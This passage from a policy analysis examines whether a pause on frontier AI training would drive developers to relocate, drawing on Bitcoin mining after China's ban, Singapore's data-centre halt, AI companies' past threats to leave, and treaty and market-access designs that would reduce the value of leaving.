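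Bitcoin's design encouraged this recovery. The network pays out a fixed number of coins for each batch, and it automatically makes the competition easier when computers drop out. Once the Chinese machines went offline, each remaining machine earned more coins for the same electricity, so miners elsewhere had an immediate reason to expand. Some Chinese owners also shipped their machines abroad. A pause in AI development would not automatically raise a foreign developer's income in this way, although the developer could gain customers from paused competitors.

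The Cambridge researchers attributed China's 21 per cent share in January 2022 to covert mining. They inferred locations from the internet addresses of computers in a sample of mining groups, and miners can disguise those addresses. Many Chinese miners may have hidden their location during the summer and stopped hiding it a few months later. If so, the fall to zero never happened, and the later return was smaller than it looks. Either way, a strict national ban had not ended mining in China.

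Moving Bitcoin mining out of China also made it dirtier. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint* (De Vries and colleagues, 2022) estimated that renewable sources supplied about 42 per cent of Bitcoin's electricity in 2020 but only 25 per cent in August 2021, partly because miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower. Moving AI training abroad could likewise make it more dangerous if the foreign site had weaker security or the developer there did less testing.

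Kazakhstan, one of the new hosts, ran short of electricity in the autumn of 2021 and began cutting off power to miners, which helps explain why its share of mining fell by January.

### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used a lot of land and electricity. By 2020, data centres accounted for about 7 per cent of the country's power consumption. Operators turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where land and power were cheaper and they could still serve customers in Singapore with little delay.

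Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024, according to the market research firm DC Byte. Much of the 2024 capacity was still being planned or built.

These numbers do not give a displacement rate, because nobody knows how much Singapore would have built without the halt. Demand for AI computing rose sharply after 2022, and companies would have built some of those sites in Johor anyway. But the halt probably helped the area grow early on. Much of the growth came after the halt ended, when Johor already had contractors and power connections for large sites. A temporary pause in AI development could similarly lead to permanent capacity in other countries.

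Singapore began accepting new data centres again in July 2022, when the government invited bids for about 60 megawatts of capacity. A new data centre could use no more than 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers, and the government favoured projects that would strengthen the economy and Singapore's international connections. A year later it awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders, including Microsoft. In 2024 it announced at least 300 megawatts more. Officials wanted Singapore to remain a regional hub, so the fear of economic loss probably influenced them, but they kept control over how much companies could build.

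Singapore and China could both tolerate work moving abroad. Singapore saved its land and power even if every data centre it turned away went to Johor, and China removed much of an industry that it considered a financial risk. A pause meant to prevent a worldwide catastrophe would have an aim that is harder to achieve, because growth abroad would undermine it. So neither case shows how a government would respond if it believed that displacement was defeating its policy.

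### Why frontier training would be harder to move

Frontier AI training is harder to split among many small sites than bitcoin mining, which anybody with cheap electricity and an internet connection can do. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of AI chips in large data centres, and much of the most advanced research takes place at or with a few big cloud companies, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They believe these companies could tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model from billing and basic hardware data. That would make it difficult to hide a run in a data centre whose owner reported to regulators. But Heim and colleagues warn that such oversight depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

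Chip supply is concentrated too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that his company receives about 40 per cent of major cloud providers' capital spending and about 80 per cent of other AI infrastructure operators', according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026). A government with access to Nvidia's order books could locate many of the new sites that are large enough to matter. American export law also gives the US government ways to block exports of the chips.

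A frontier developer also has to protect its site. Thieves who copied its model weights would get the result of the training without paying for it, whereas a bitcoin miner has no comparable file to lose. Physical attack is another concern in parts of the Gulf. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in November that regional conflict had affected some plans, and that the country would designate data centres as critical infrastructure and protect them during fighting (Khaleej Times, *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating*, 2026).

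For these reasons, the displacement rate would probably be far lower for frontier training than for bitcoin mining, at least during the first year or two. Even a low rate might be too high if the displaced compute ended up in one data centre large enough for a dangerous run.

### Governments that court AI companies

Several governments already compete for AI companies, although none has publicly offered refuge from a pause. Britain approached Anthropic in early 2026, after the US Defence Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance in the United States or for autonomous weapons. In March London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Amodei to ask for a meeting about expanding in the city, and promised a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move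 to London*.

By April British officials had drafted proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and take a dual share listing, with support from the prime minister's office, according to Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports*. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* puts the company's British staff at about 200 at the time. Neither report mentions an offer of chips or power for frontier training. Britain mainly wanted jobs and investment. Losing these would have been an economic loss to the United States but would not have moved much restricted work abroad.

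Britain also had little ability to protect the company from American rules. When the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June, White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. In its letter lifting the controls, the department reserved the right to reconsider, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

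The Gulf states offer more of what frontier training needs. The five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is expected to cost more than $30 billion, and Saudi Arabia's Humain wants more than six gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2034, The National reports. Gulf governments can also promise to build despite public opposition. Al Olama said that some foreign politicians had lost elections over data centres, while the UAE was "doubling down". By 20 November, US voters had backed limits on data centres in 53 of 54 relevant local ballot measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

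Private companies sometimes appeal to developers more directly. In a press release on Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, the AI company Haltia.AI urged developers to escape a proposed Californian safety law by coming to Dubai. Haltia.AI operates there and was promoting itself, so its invitation is not evidence of what the UAE government would offer a developer whose work was paused.

Dependence on American chips limits how freely Gulf governments could host restricted work. Licences for Saudi Arabia and the UAE reportedly required them to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The Commerce Department had considered requiring operators of very large clusters in other countries to invest in the United States too, but withdrew the draft in March 2026. On 16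 November it issued new restrictions to stop Chinese developers from reaching American technology through overseas data centres, as Tang (2026) reported in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*. These may not affect an American developer that rents a site in Abu Dhabi, because they target China, but they show that the US government is paying attention to who uses such sites.

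Trump's proposed tax would discourage foreign construction more broadly. He named no rate or start date, and IBTimes UK notes that Congress, not the president, holds the constitutional power to tax. The tax might never be enacted, but a company considering a foreign site now has to allow for it.

A host might also decide that sheltering a paused developer was not worth the risk. In November the UAE and eight other American partners pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology, and the UAE could lose its supply of chips if it helped a company evade an American pause. Some other destinations may become less permissive. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chiara Spina of the business school Insead told The National that the UAE's advantage would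 lie in extremely safe data centres. A reputation for safety would attract ordinary customers, but the UAE could damage it by taking in a developer that had left home to avoid safety rules.

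## Threats to leave over AI rules, 2023 to 2026

AI companies and their allies have repeatedly warned that new rules would drive them away, but no frontier developer seems to have moved its research or training to another country because of them. Most of the warnings were about smaller steps than moving that work abroad.

A company that withdraws a product from a market loses its sales there but escapes rules that apply only to sellers. Moving its headquarters may change its taxes, but not the rules that apply where its customers are. Cancelling a planned site deprives a government of hoped-for investment. Moving research or training is the only one of these steps that could let a developer continue work that a pause had forbidden at home.

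The table compares the five main cases.

| Case | Who warned | What would have left | Would the rule still have applied? | What officials did | What else could explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive | Products | Not if OpenAI stopped selling in the EU | Rejected the threat and passed binding rules for large models | OpenAI's lobbying since 2022 |
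| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI and a member of Congress | Engineers, company registrations, products | Yes, for any company doing business in the state, according to its sponsor | The governor vetoed it | Heavy lobbying, doubts about the bill's design |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | OpenAI executives, according to the press | Headquarters | Probably | The attorney general accepted it, with conditions | OpenAI's own concessions |
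| Colorado's AI law, 2024–26 | Local businesses | Offices and jobs | Yes, for decisions about Coloradans | Delayed the law, then replaced it | A lawsuit, federal pressure, the governor's doubts |
| British data centre, 2026 | OpenAI | A planned site | No, for costs and rules tied to the site | No known concession | OpenAI was cutting its spending |

### OpenAI and the European Union

In May 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. On 24 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He objected mainly to the strict duties for "high risk" systems, which might have applied to OpenAI's GPT-4.

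Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, had replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers wouldn't be "blackmailed by American companies". The Decoder (2023) called Altman's statement obvious, arguing that OpenAI would never have left such a large market to Google.

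Altman's wording supports the milder reading, because he spoke of technical limits on what OpenAI could do, not of rules it would refuse to follow. Moving an office wouldn't have exempted the company from the EU AI Act, since Article 2 covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. To avoid the Act, OpenAI would have had to give up its European customers.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. OpenAI could evidently leave a market very quickly, but it preferred to change its product and return.

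The EU dropped some of the wording that OpenAI disliked. Documents obtained by TIME show that the company had lobbied on the subject since June 2022 and sent officials a seven-page paper that September, arguing that its general-purpose models were not inherently high risk. It asked them to scrap an amendment covering AI-generated text that people might mistake for human writing. The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave large "foundation models" a separate, shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said OpenAI got what it asked for.

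Altman's remark can't have caused most of this, because Parliament's committees had approved the separate category on 11 May, almost two weeks before he spoke. The documents are much better evidence for lobbying.

At the end of June, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, warned that the law could lead innovative companies to move their activities abroad and investors to withdraw (Fortune, 2023). In the autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for letting makers of foundation models regulate themselves. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November, supporters of strict rules argued that Europe couldn't rely on voluntary promises by visionary leaders, according to Reuters' *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023).

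The final law, agreed that December, imposed binding duties on all general-purpose models and stricter ones on the most capable. OpenAI stayed in the EU, opened an office in Dublin, and in 2025 signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. In May 2026 EU bodies agreed to delay parts of the Act, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The agreement came three years after Altman's remark, so the delay cannot be confidently attributed to the remark.

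### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a safety bill aimed at the largest AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and some later versions of them. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a disaster, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

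Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, warned the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. OpenAI (2024) quoted her in a letter opposing the bill, and added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". OpenAI didn't say in the letter that it would leave, and mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

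Wiener answered that leaving would make no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. The bill's text supports him on moving headquarters, since it defines a developer as whoever trains a covered model and doesn't mention where the company is based. Incorporating elsewhere would have achieved even less, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already Delaware corporations.

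His reply also weakens the prediction about engineers. If the bill slowed every developer that sold to Californians, an engineer who moved to Texas to join one of them would face the same slowdown. To escape the bill, a company would have had to stop doing business in California, losing its customers there as well as its offices. Even then, courts would have had to decide how far a state may regulate training beyond its borders, but they never did because the bill didn't become law.

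Wiener also pointed out that companies had predicted an exodus over California's data privacy law but it never happened, as Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* reports. This is a reason to discount such warnings, though a privacy law burdens companies differently from a law about AI training.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might well be warranted.

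Governor Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 didn't mention companies leaving. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was aware of what the state could lose. But he credited its lead to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, none of which the bill would have taken away. He also worried that the bill could curtail innovation, but he could have believed that without expecting any company to move.

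Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he didn't state, since he was under pressure from several directions. The technology industry had lobbied intensely against the bill, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress also opposed it. The industry was divided, however. On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also supported it.

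A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the plan because a non-profit controlled the business and states supervise charities' assets. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the change. About $19 billion of investors' money depended on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said it had no concrete plans to move.

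Moving its headquarters out of California would probably not have solved OpenAI's problem. Its non-profit had built up its assets in the state, and the state's attorney general could have gone to court to stop them from leaving. OpenAI would still have needed Delaware's approval. A court fight might have delayed the investment the move was meant to save.

The two sides settled within weeks. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, set out Rob Bonta's conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring. The non-profit kept control of the new company. OpenAI had conceded this in May, after talks with both attorneys general and months before the press reported any discussion of leaving. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics thought Bonta had settled for too little.

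Bonta announced that OpenAI had also committed to remaining in California. Altman wrote on X that he had told Bonta the company wouldn't threaten to leave if the state sued it. If that is accurate, OpenAI made no explicit threat, but a promise to stay matters to officials only if they think the company might leave. The press report could have made the promise matter more to them, regardless of who leaked the story or why.

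### Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. It regulated the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or medical care, and didn't concern frontier training. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the original law.

Businesses said the law would push companies out of Colorado or make them hire elsewhere. This was doubtful for software companies, because the law covered anyone doing business in the state. A firm that moved to Texas would still have had to comply when selling hiring software to employers in Denver. Employers had more to gain from moving. If an employer moved 500 jobs to Texas, most of the applicants would no longer live in Colorado, so the law would apply to far fewer of its decisions.

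Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 regular session. That summer, lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. According to Government Technology, more than 50 civil society groups had backed an alternative bill and said further delay would reward business groups for their "intransigence" in negotiations. Polis then set up a working group to propose a replacement.

In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked Colorado from enforcing its AI law. xAI had sued, and the US Justice Department had joined the case on its side (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced a replacement four days after the judge's order, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law mainly requires companies to keep records, tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision, and respect certain rights (Davis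 Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it.

Polis said replacing the old law would boost innovation in Colorado, according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026), which describes the replacement as business-backed. Fear of losing companies may have been part of the reason for the change. But businesses were already giving these warnings in 2025, when attempts to amend the law failed. By spring 2026 the state also faced a court order and a hostile federal government. Goodwin lists the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the pressures that led to the rewrite. The working group had started months before the court order, so the lawsuit can't fully explain the rewrite either.

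xAI isn't a Colorado company. It had no headquarters to remove from the state, and it got further by suing than local firms had by warning that they would leave.

### The British data centre

In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a data centre project in north-east England, with the chip maker Nvidia and the cloud company Nscale. It was to start with 8,000 AI chips and could grow to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). On 9 April 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

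This resembles a capital strike as Young and colleagues define it, because OpenAI linked future investment to better conditions. But the company didn't name a rule in its statement or say what change would be enough. The Next Web identified Britain's copyright rules for AI as the regulatory obstacle. Those rules apply mainly to copying that takes place in Britain, so a developer can avoid them by training elsewhere. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images dropped a claim over the training of an image model, partly because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. Developers could avoid a pause that covered only training in Britain in the same way.

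OpenAI also had reasons for the pause that had nothing to do with Britain. Bloomberg describes it as cutting its spending before a stock market listing. Semafor notes that it had decided not to expand its main data centre in Texas and shut down its video app. If OpenAI was cutting back in a state with cheap energy and a friendly government, it might have paused the British project whatever ministers did.

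The pause embarrassed the government, and one opposition politician called it a "wake-up call". But it doesn't seem to have made ministers more cautious about regulating AI companies. In October they proposed powers to inspect and test the products of AI firms anywhere in the world, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

Britain also lost little frontier training when it lost the project. The initial 8,000 chips were fewer than the 10,000 that Barnett gives as the low end for a frontier run, and OpenAI had presented the site mainly as a place to run its models for British users.

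### Since September 2026

No frontier developer appears to have publicly threatened to leave over AI rules since September 2026, although several governments would like to host one. Austria, for instance, hopes to attract leading laboratories, according to *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026).

Some developers have asked for more regulation. In October, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*). OpenAI has suggested that Britain needs rules specific to AI, months after it cited regulation as a reason to pause its data centre there. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, because a company can want clear safety rules and still dislike copyright law.

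Andrew Ferguson, who heads the US Federal Trade Commission, has said that companies seeking new rules and exemptions from competition law could be "moat digging", meaning trying to keep smaller rivals out. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, which quotes the remark, also reports that Anthropic didn't submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first time a developer had skipped this for a major model. The testing is voluntary, so Anthropic could decline it without relocating any operations or breaking a rule.

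The lack of recent threats may be weak evidence of what companies would do in a pause. They have no need to threaten a president who already opposes a slowdown, and those asking for regulation expect to influence it.

### Separating exit from lobbying

None of the five cases isolates the effect of a threat to leave. In the EU, the order of events suggests that lobbying explains the outcome better than the threat does. In Colorado, the lawsuit and the working group explain the timing more fully than the relocation claims do. In Britain, there was no clear concession to explain. OpenAI's settlement with Bonta is harder to interpret, because a private discussion of leaving could have affected the talks without appearing in any public document.

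The Californian veto is weak evidence that warnings work. Opponents predicted that companies would leave, and Governor Newsom rejected the bill, but he would probably have done so without the warnings. Suppose the other pressures alone gave a 60 per cent chance of a veto, and the warnings, if they worked, raised it to 70 per cent. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the warnings did or didn't work should, after seeing the veto, put the chance that they worked at only about 54 per cent.

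A better test would compare two rules that companies lobbied against equally hard, only one of which they could escape by leaving. If officials weakened that rule and kept the other, the threat to leave would be a more likely cause than the lobbying. Internal government records would also help, as they would in the British medicines dispute.

### Why a pause would be different

All five cases involved rules or costs much lighter than a pause. In the earlier example, moving cost the developer $20 billion. If a safety law cost that developer $100 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork, the savings from escaping it completely would take 200 years to cover the move. OpenAI's decision to stay in Europe and California under rules like these is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that the company would stay under a long ban on its most important work.

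Governments also had less reason to hold firm in these cases than they would during a pause. Newsom gave up precautions that he considered badly designed, and Colorado gave up some protection against unfair decisions. Neither expected a catastrophe to result. A government that had stopped frontier training because it feared a catastrophe would have far more to lose by giving way, so these retreats don't show that it would do the same.

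A pause would therefore make a threat to leave more believable and a refusal more likely. The cases since 2023 can't show which effect would be stronger. They also mostly concern proposals, whereas a company during a pause would be trying to undo a law already in force. Colorado comes closest, since its legislature had passed the original law, but opponents replaced it before it took effect.

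## How laws and agreements change the value of leaving

A company's options for leaving depend on law as well as geography. Farrell and Newman (2015) argue in *Structuring Power* that these options result from political struggles and are not fixed by globalisation. When two countries' rules clash, officials often set up an international forum to settle the matter. Farrell and Newman point out that the forum gives governments and companies another place to fight over exit.

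Export and financial controls can block a move. A government can also make the move less rewarding by closing its market to companies that leave, acting together with other countries, paying companies to stay, or convincing them that threats won't shorten the pause.

### Rules that follow the product

A market-access rule binds any firm that sells in a jurisdiction, wherever the firm is based. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how European Union rules of this kind spread around the world. A company that must meet the EU's standard for its European customers often finds it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Bradford thinks this happens only under certain conditions:

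- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and the legal power to enforce its rules.
- The government wants stricter standards than other governments do.
- The rule applies to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers.
- Companies can't easily separate what they do for this market from what they do elsewhere.

The EU's data protection law shows how much the last condition matters. When it took effect in 2018, Microsoft gave customers worldwide the main rights in it. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish company to its American one so that the law wouldn't cover them.

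Developers train a frontier model once and then serve everybody with it, but a developer could sell its old model in the country with the pause and its new one everywhere else. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it kept a new model that handles images as well as text out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A rule that only bans the sale of models trained in breach of a pause would therefore leave training abroad worthwhile for a company with enough customers in other countries.

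A tougher rule would ban a developer from selling anything in the country if it trained above the limit anywhere. In the earlier example of a 60-month pause, leaving was worth $64 billion more than staying. The forbidden training would begin after 18 months, so the developer would lose its domestic sales for the remaining 42. The ban would cancel the gain if existing models earned more than about $1.5 billion a month in domestic profit. The United States might be a large enough market for that. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was almost $6 billion a month in the third quarter, although only the American part, minus the cost of serving those customers, would count. Most other countries are too small to deter a developer this way on their own.

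### A model that never goes on sale

A developer could also train a model abroad and use it only inside the company, for example to write code and run experiments for the next model. Companies already use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025).

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers such models. The Act isn't a pause, but it is a market-access law for AI, so it gives some idea of which models a similar rule would cover. The table applies Pistillo's arguments to a model trained outside the EU.

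| What the developer does | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to customers in the EU | Yes |
| Lets its own staff in the EU use the model | Arguably, because they are users located in the EU |
| Uses the model abroad and sends the results to staff in the EU | Arguably, because they use its output in the EU |
| Uses the model abroad and keeps the results there | Apparently not, because nothing reaches the EU |
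| Is still training the model | Probably not, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes into use |

Even the second and third rows are uncertain. The Act's preamble exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might claim that exemption for research. Pistillo reads the Act's exceptions narrowly, and a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the next product.

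The last two rows matter most for a pause because they describe the work that a pause is meant to stop. The regulator could bar the developer from selling anything that work produced, if it could find out how the developer had made it. That would reduce the profit from leaving, but an internal model could cause a disaster or be stolen before the company had anything to sell.

A government could try to reach the foreign site through the company that owns it. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers keep records of large training runs and cut off customers who break the rules. Several of the biggest providers are American and run data centres in many countries, so an American law could require this of them abroad. Such a law wouldn't help if the developer or the host state owned the data centre.

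### An agreement that leaves few places to go

If several countries adopt the same limit, a company gains nothing by moving between them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the treaty that Barnett's design builds on. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

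Under the draft, members ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers used for near-frontier models in mid-2025. Runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, members must also move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors monitor, though the owners keep their chips. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use.

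The draft also restricts research, as Barnett's design does. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. These restrictions would be difficult to write in detail, since much ordinary work on making models cheaper to run also helps with training.

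The provisions on non-members do most to reduce the value of leaving. Members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse them to everyone else. They would be stricter about the machines that make chips, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. A non-member could rent chips inside the coalition, but inspectors would see how it used them. A developer that moved to a non-member would therefore struggle to equip its new site. In the earlier example, if the lack of chips stretched the rebuilding from 18 months to 50, even a 60-month pause would leave only ten months of frontier work. That work would be worth $20 billion, exactly what the move cost.

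A coalition without China would be much weaker, because China is developing its own chip supply and could equip a developer that the others had cut off. Poorer countries might also hesitate to join. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) claims that AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. A government that believes this will want something in return for its support. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and allowing sanctions against those that refuse to join. They acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist.

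### What happened to the global minimum tax

The global minimum corporate tax gives some indication of whether an agreement like this would last. In October 2021, 137 countries agreed to apply a 15 per cent minimum tax to multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Side-by-Side Agreement Reshapes US Canadian Subsidiaries' Tax* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, led the negotiations.

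The agreement doesn't need every tax haven to cooperate. Suppose a company books $1 billion of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent. The company pays $50 million there, and the country where its parent company is based collects another $100 million to bring the total to 15 per cent. If that country doesn't, others where the group operates can. The haven can collect the $100 million first with its own top-up tax, and it has good reason to, because the company would otherwise pay that money to another country. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large multinationals in 2025.

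But the United States never adopted the rules, and in 2025 Republicans in Congress drafted a "revenge tax" on companies and investors from countries they accused of taxing American firms unfairly. They dropped it in June, when the Trump administration renegotiated the deal with the other members of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies, according to The Independent's *US-based multinational companies will be exempt from global tax deal*. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that nearly 150 countries had accepted the change and agreed not to collect the missing tax from groups with an American parent company, on the grounds that American law already taxed those groups' foreign profits enough.

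The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* that groups based elsewhere still owe the tax, and that American groups still pay the top-up taxes that individual countries charge on profits made there. But Bermuda now has less reason to keep its tax on American groups, since no country except the United States could collect the difference if Bermuda stopped. The agreement was meant to make moving pointless, but Mayer Brown adds that the exemption might encourage some foreign companies to move their parent company to the United States.

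The US government obtained the exemption from the minimum tax for American companies by threatening to tax other countries' firms. As far as the public record shows, the companies didn't obtain it by leaving. An AI treaty would face the same danger, and an exemption would do it more harm. The minimum tax can still raise money without American companies, but an AI treaty that exempted American developers would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain. The US also reversed its position after an election, since the Biden administration had been a main promoter of the tax.

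### Paying companies to stay

A government acting alone could offer a developer money to stay. Unlike a higher compute limit, money doesn't weaken the pause. In the example, the developer would need about $64 billion to stay through a 60-month pause. If three developers made the same threat to leave and only one would really go, paying all three would cost $192 billion.

Paying companies to stay also shows them that threats work. In 1989, Illinois gave Sears large incentives to keep its headquarters in the state. When the incentives were about to run out in 2011, Sears considered leaving again, and Illinois agreed to tax credits worth up to $150 million over ten years. Sears went bankrupt in 2018. The deals may have kept some jobs in Illinois for longer, but Sears had an obvious opportunity to ask for another deal when the first was about to end.

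Spreading the payments over time can remove part of this problem. In the example, the gain from leaving shrinks by $2 billion a month and runs out after 32 months. The government could therefore pay the company $2 billion a month until then, as long as it stayed and obeyed the limit. At every point, the remaining payments would equal what the company could gain by leaving. If the pause ended early, the government would save the rest. It would still need to know the company's costs, which the company has an incentive to misstate.

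Any developer that shows it meets the published conditions should get the same terms. A private deal with one company would encourage its rivals to find out what that company had said to get the deal. But offering the same terms to every qualifying developer costs more, and voters might object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies to obey the law.

### Making a pause hard to relax

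A company has little reason to threaten officials who can't give it what it wants. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the power to make concessions. Governments use this idea when they let an independent central bank set interest rates, so that ministers can't cut rates before an election.

A legislature could similarly fix the length of a pause in law, publish the conditions for ending it, or give the decision to a body that isn't responsible for economic growth. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues contains a very strong constraint of this kind. Both the United States and China would have to agree to any permanent increase in the limits, so a company that persuaded the US government would still have to persuade China's. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting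 posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

As the earlier example showed, a developer that expects its lobbying to end the pause early has little reason to move. A law that convinced it that lobbying could not shorten the pause would stop empty threats to leave but make some real departures more likely. A government that binds itself to the pause therefore also needs to make leaving unattractive, for example through a treaty or a market-access rule that covers the whole company.

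Officials may also be wrong about the danger. Suppose a pause costs $100 billion a year, and there is a 30 per cent chance that researchers will show after two years that it is unnecessary. A five-year term that nobody can shorten would waste an expected $90 billion, because the last three years might not be needed. If the fixed term also cuts the chance of a dangerous early end by 20 percentage points, it is worthwhile only if such an end would do more than $450 billion of harm. People who expect a catastrophe will put the harm far higher than that, but the fixed term will seem reckless to those who doubt the danger.

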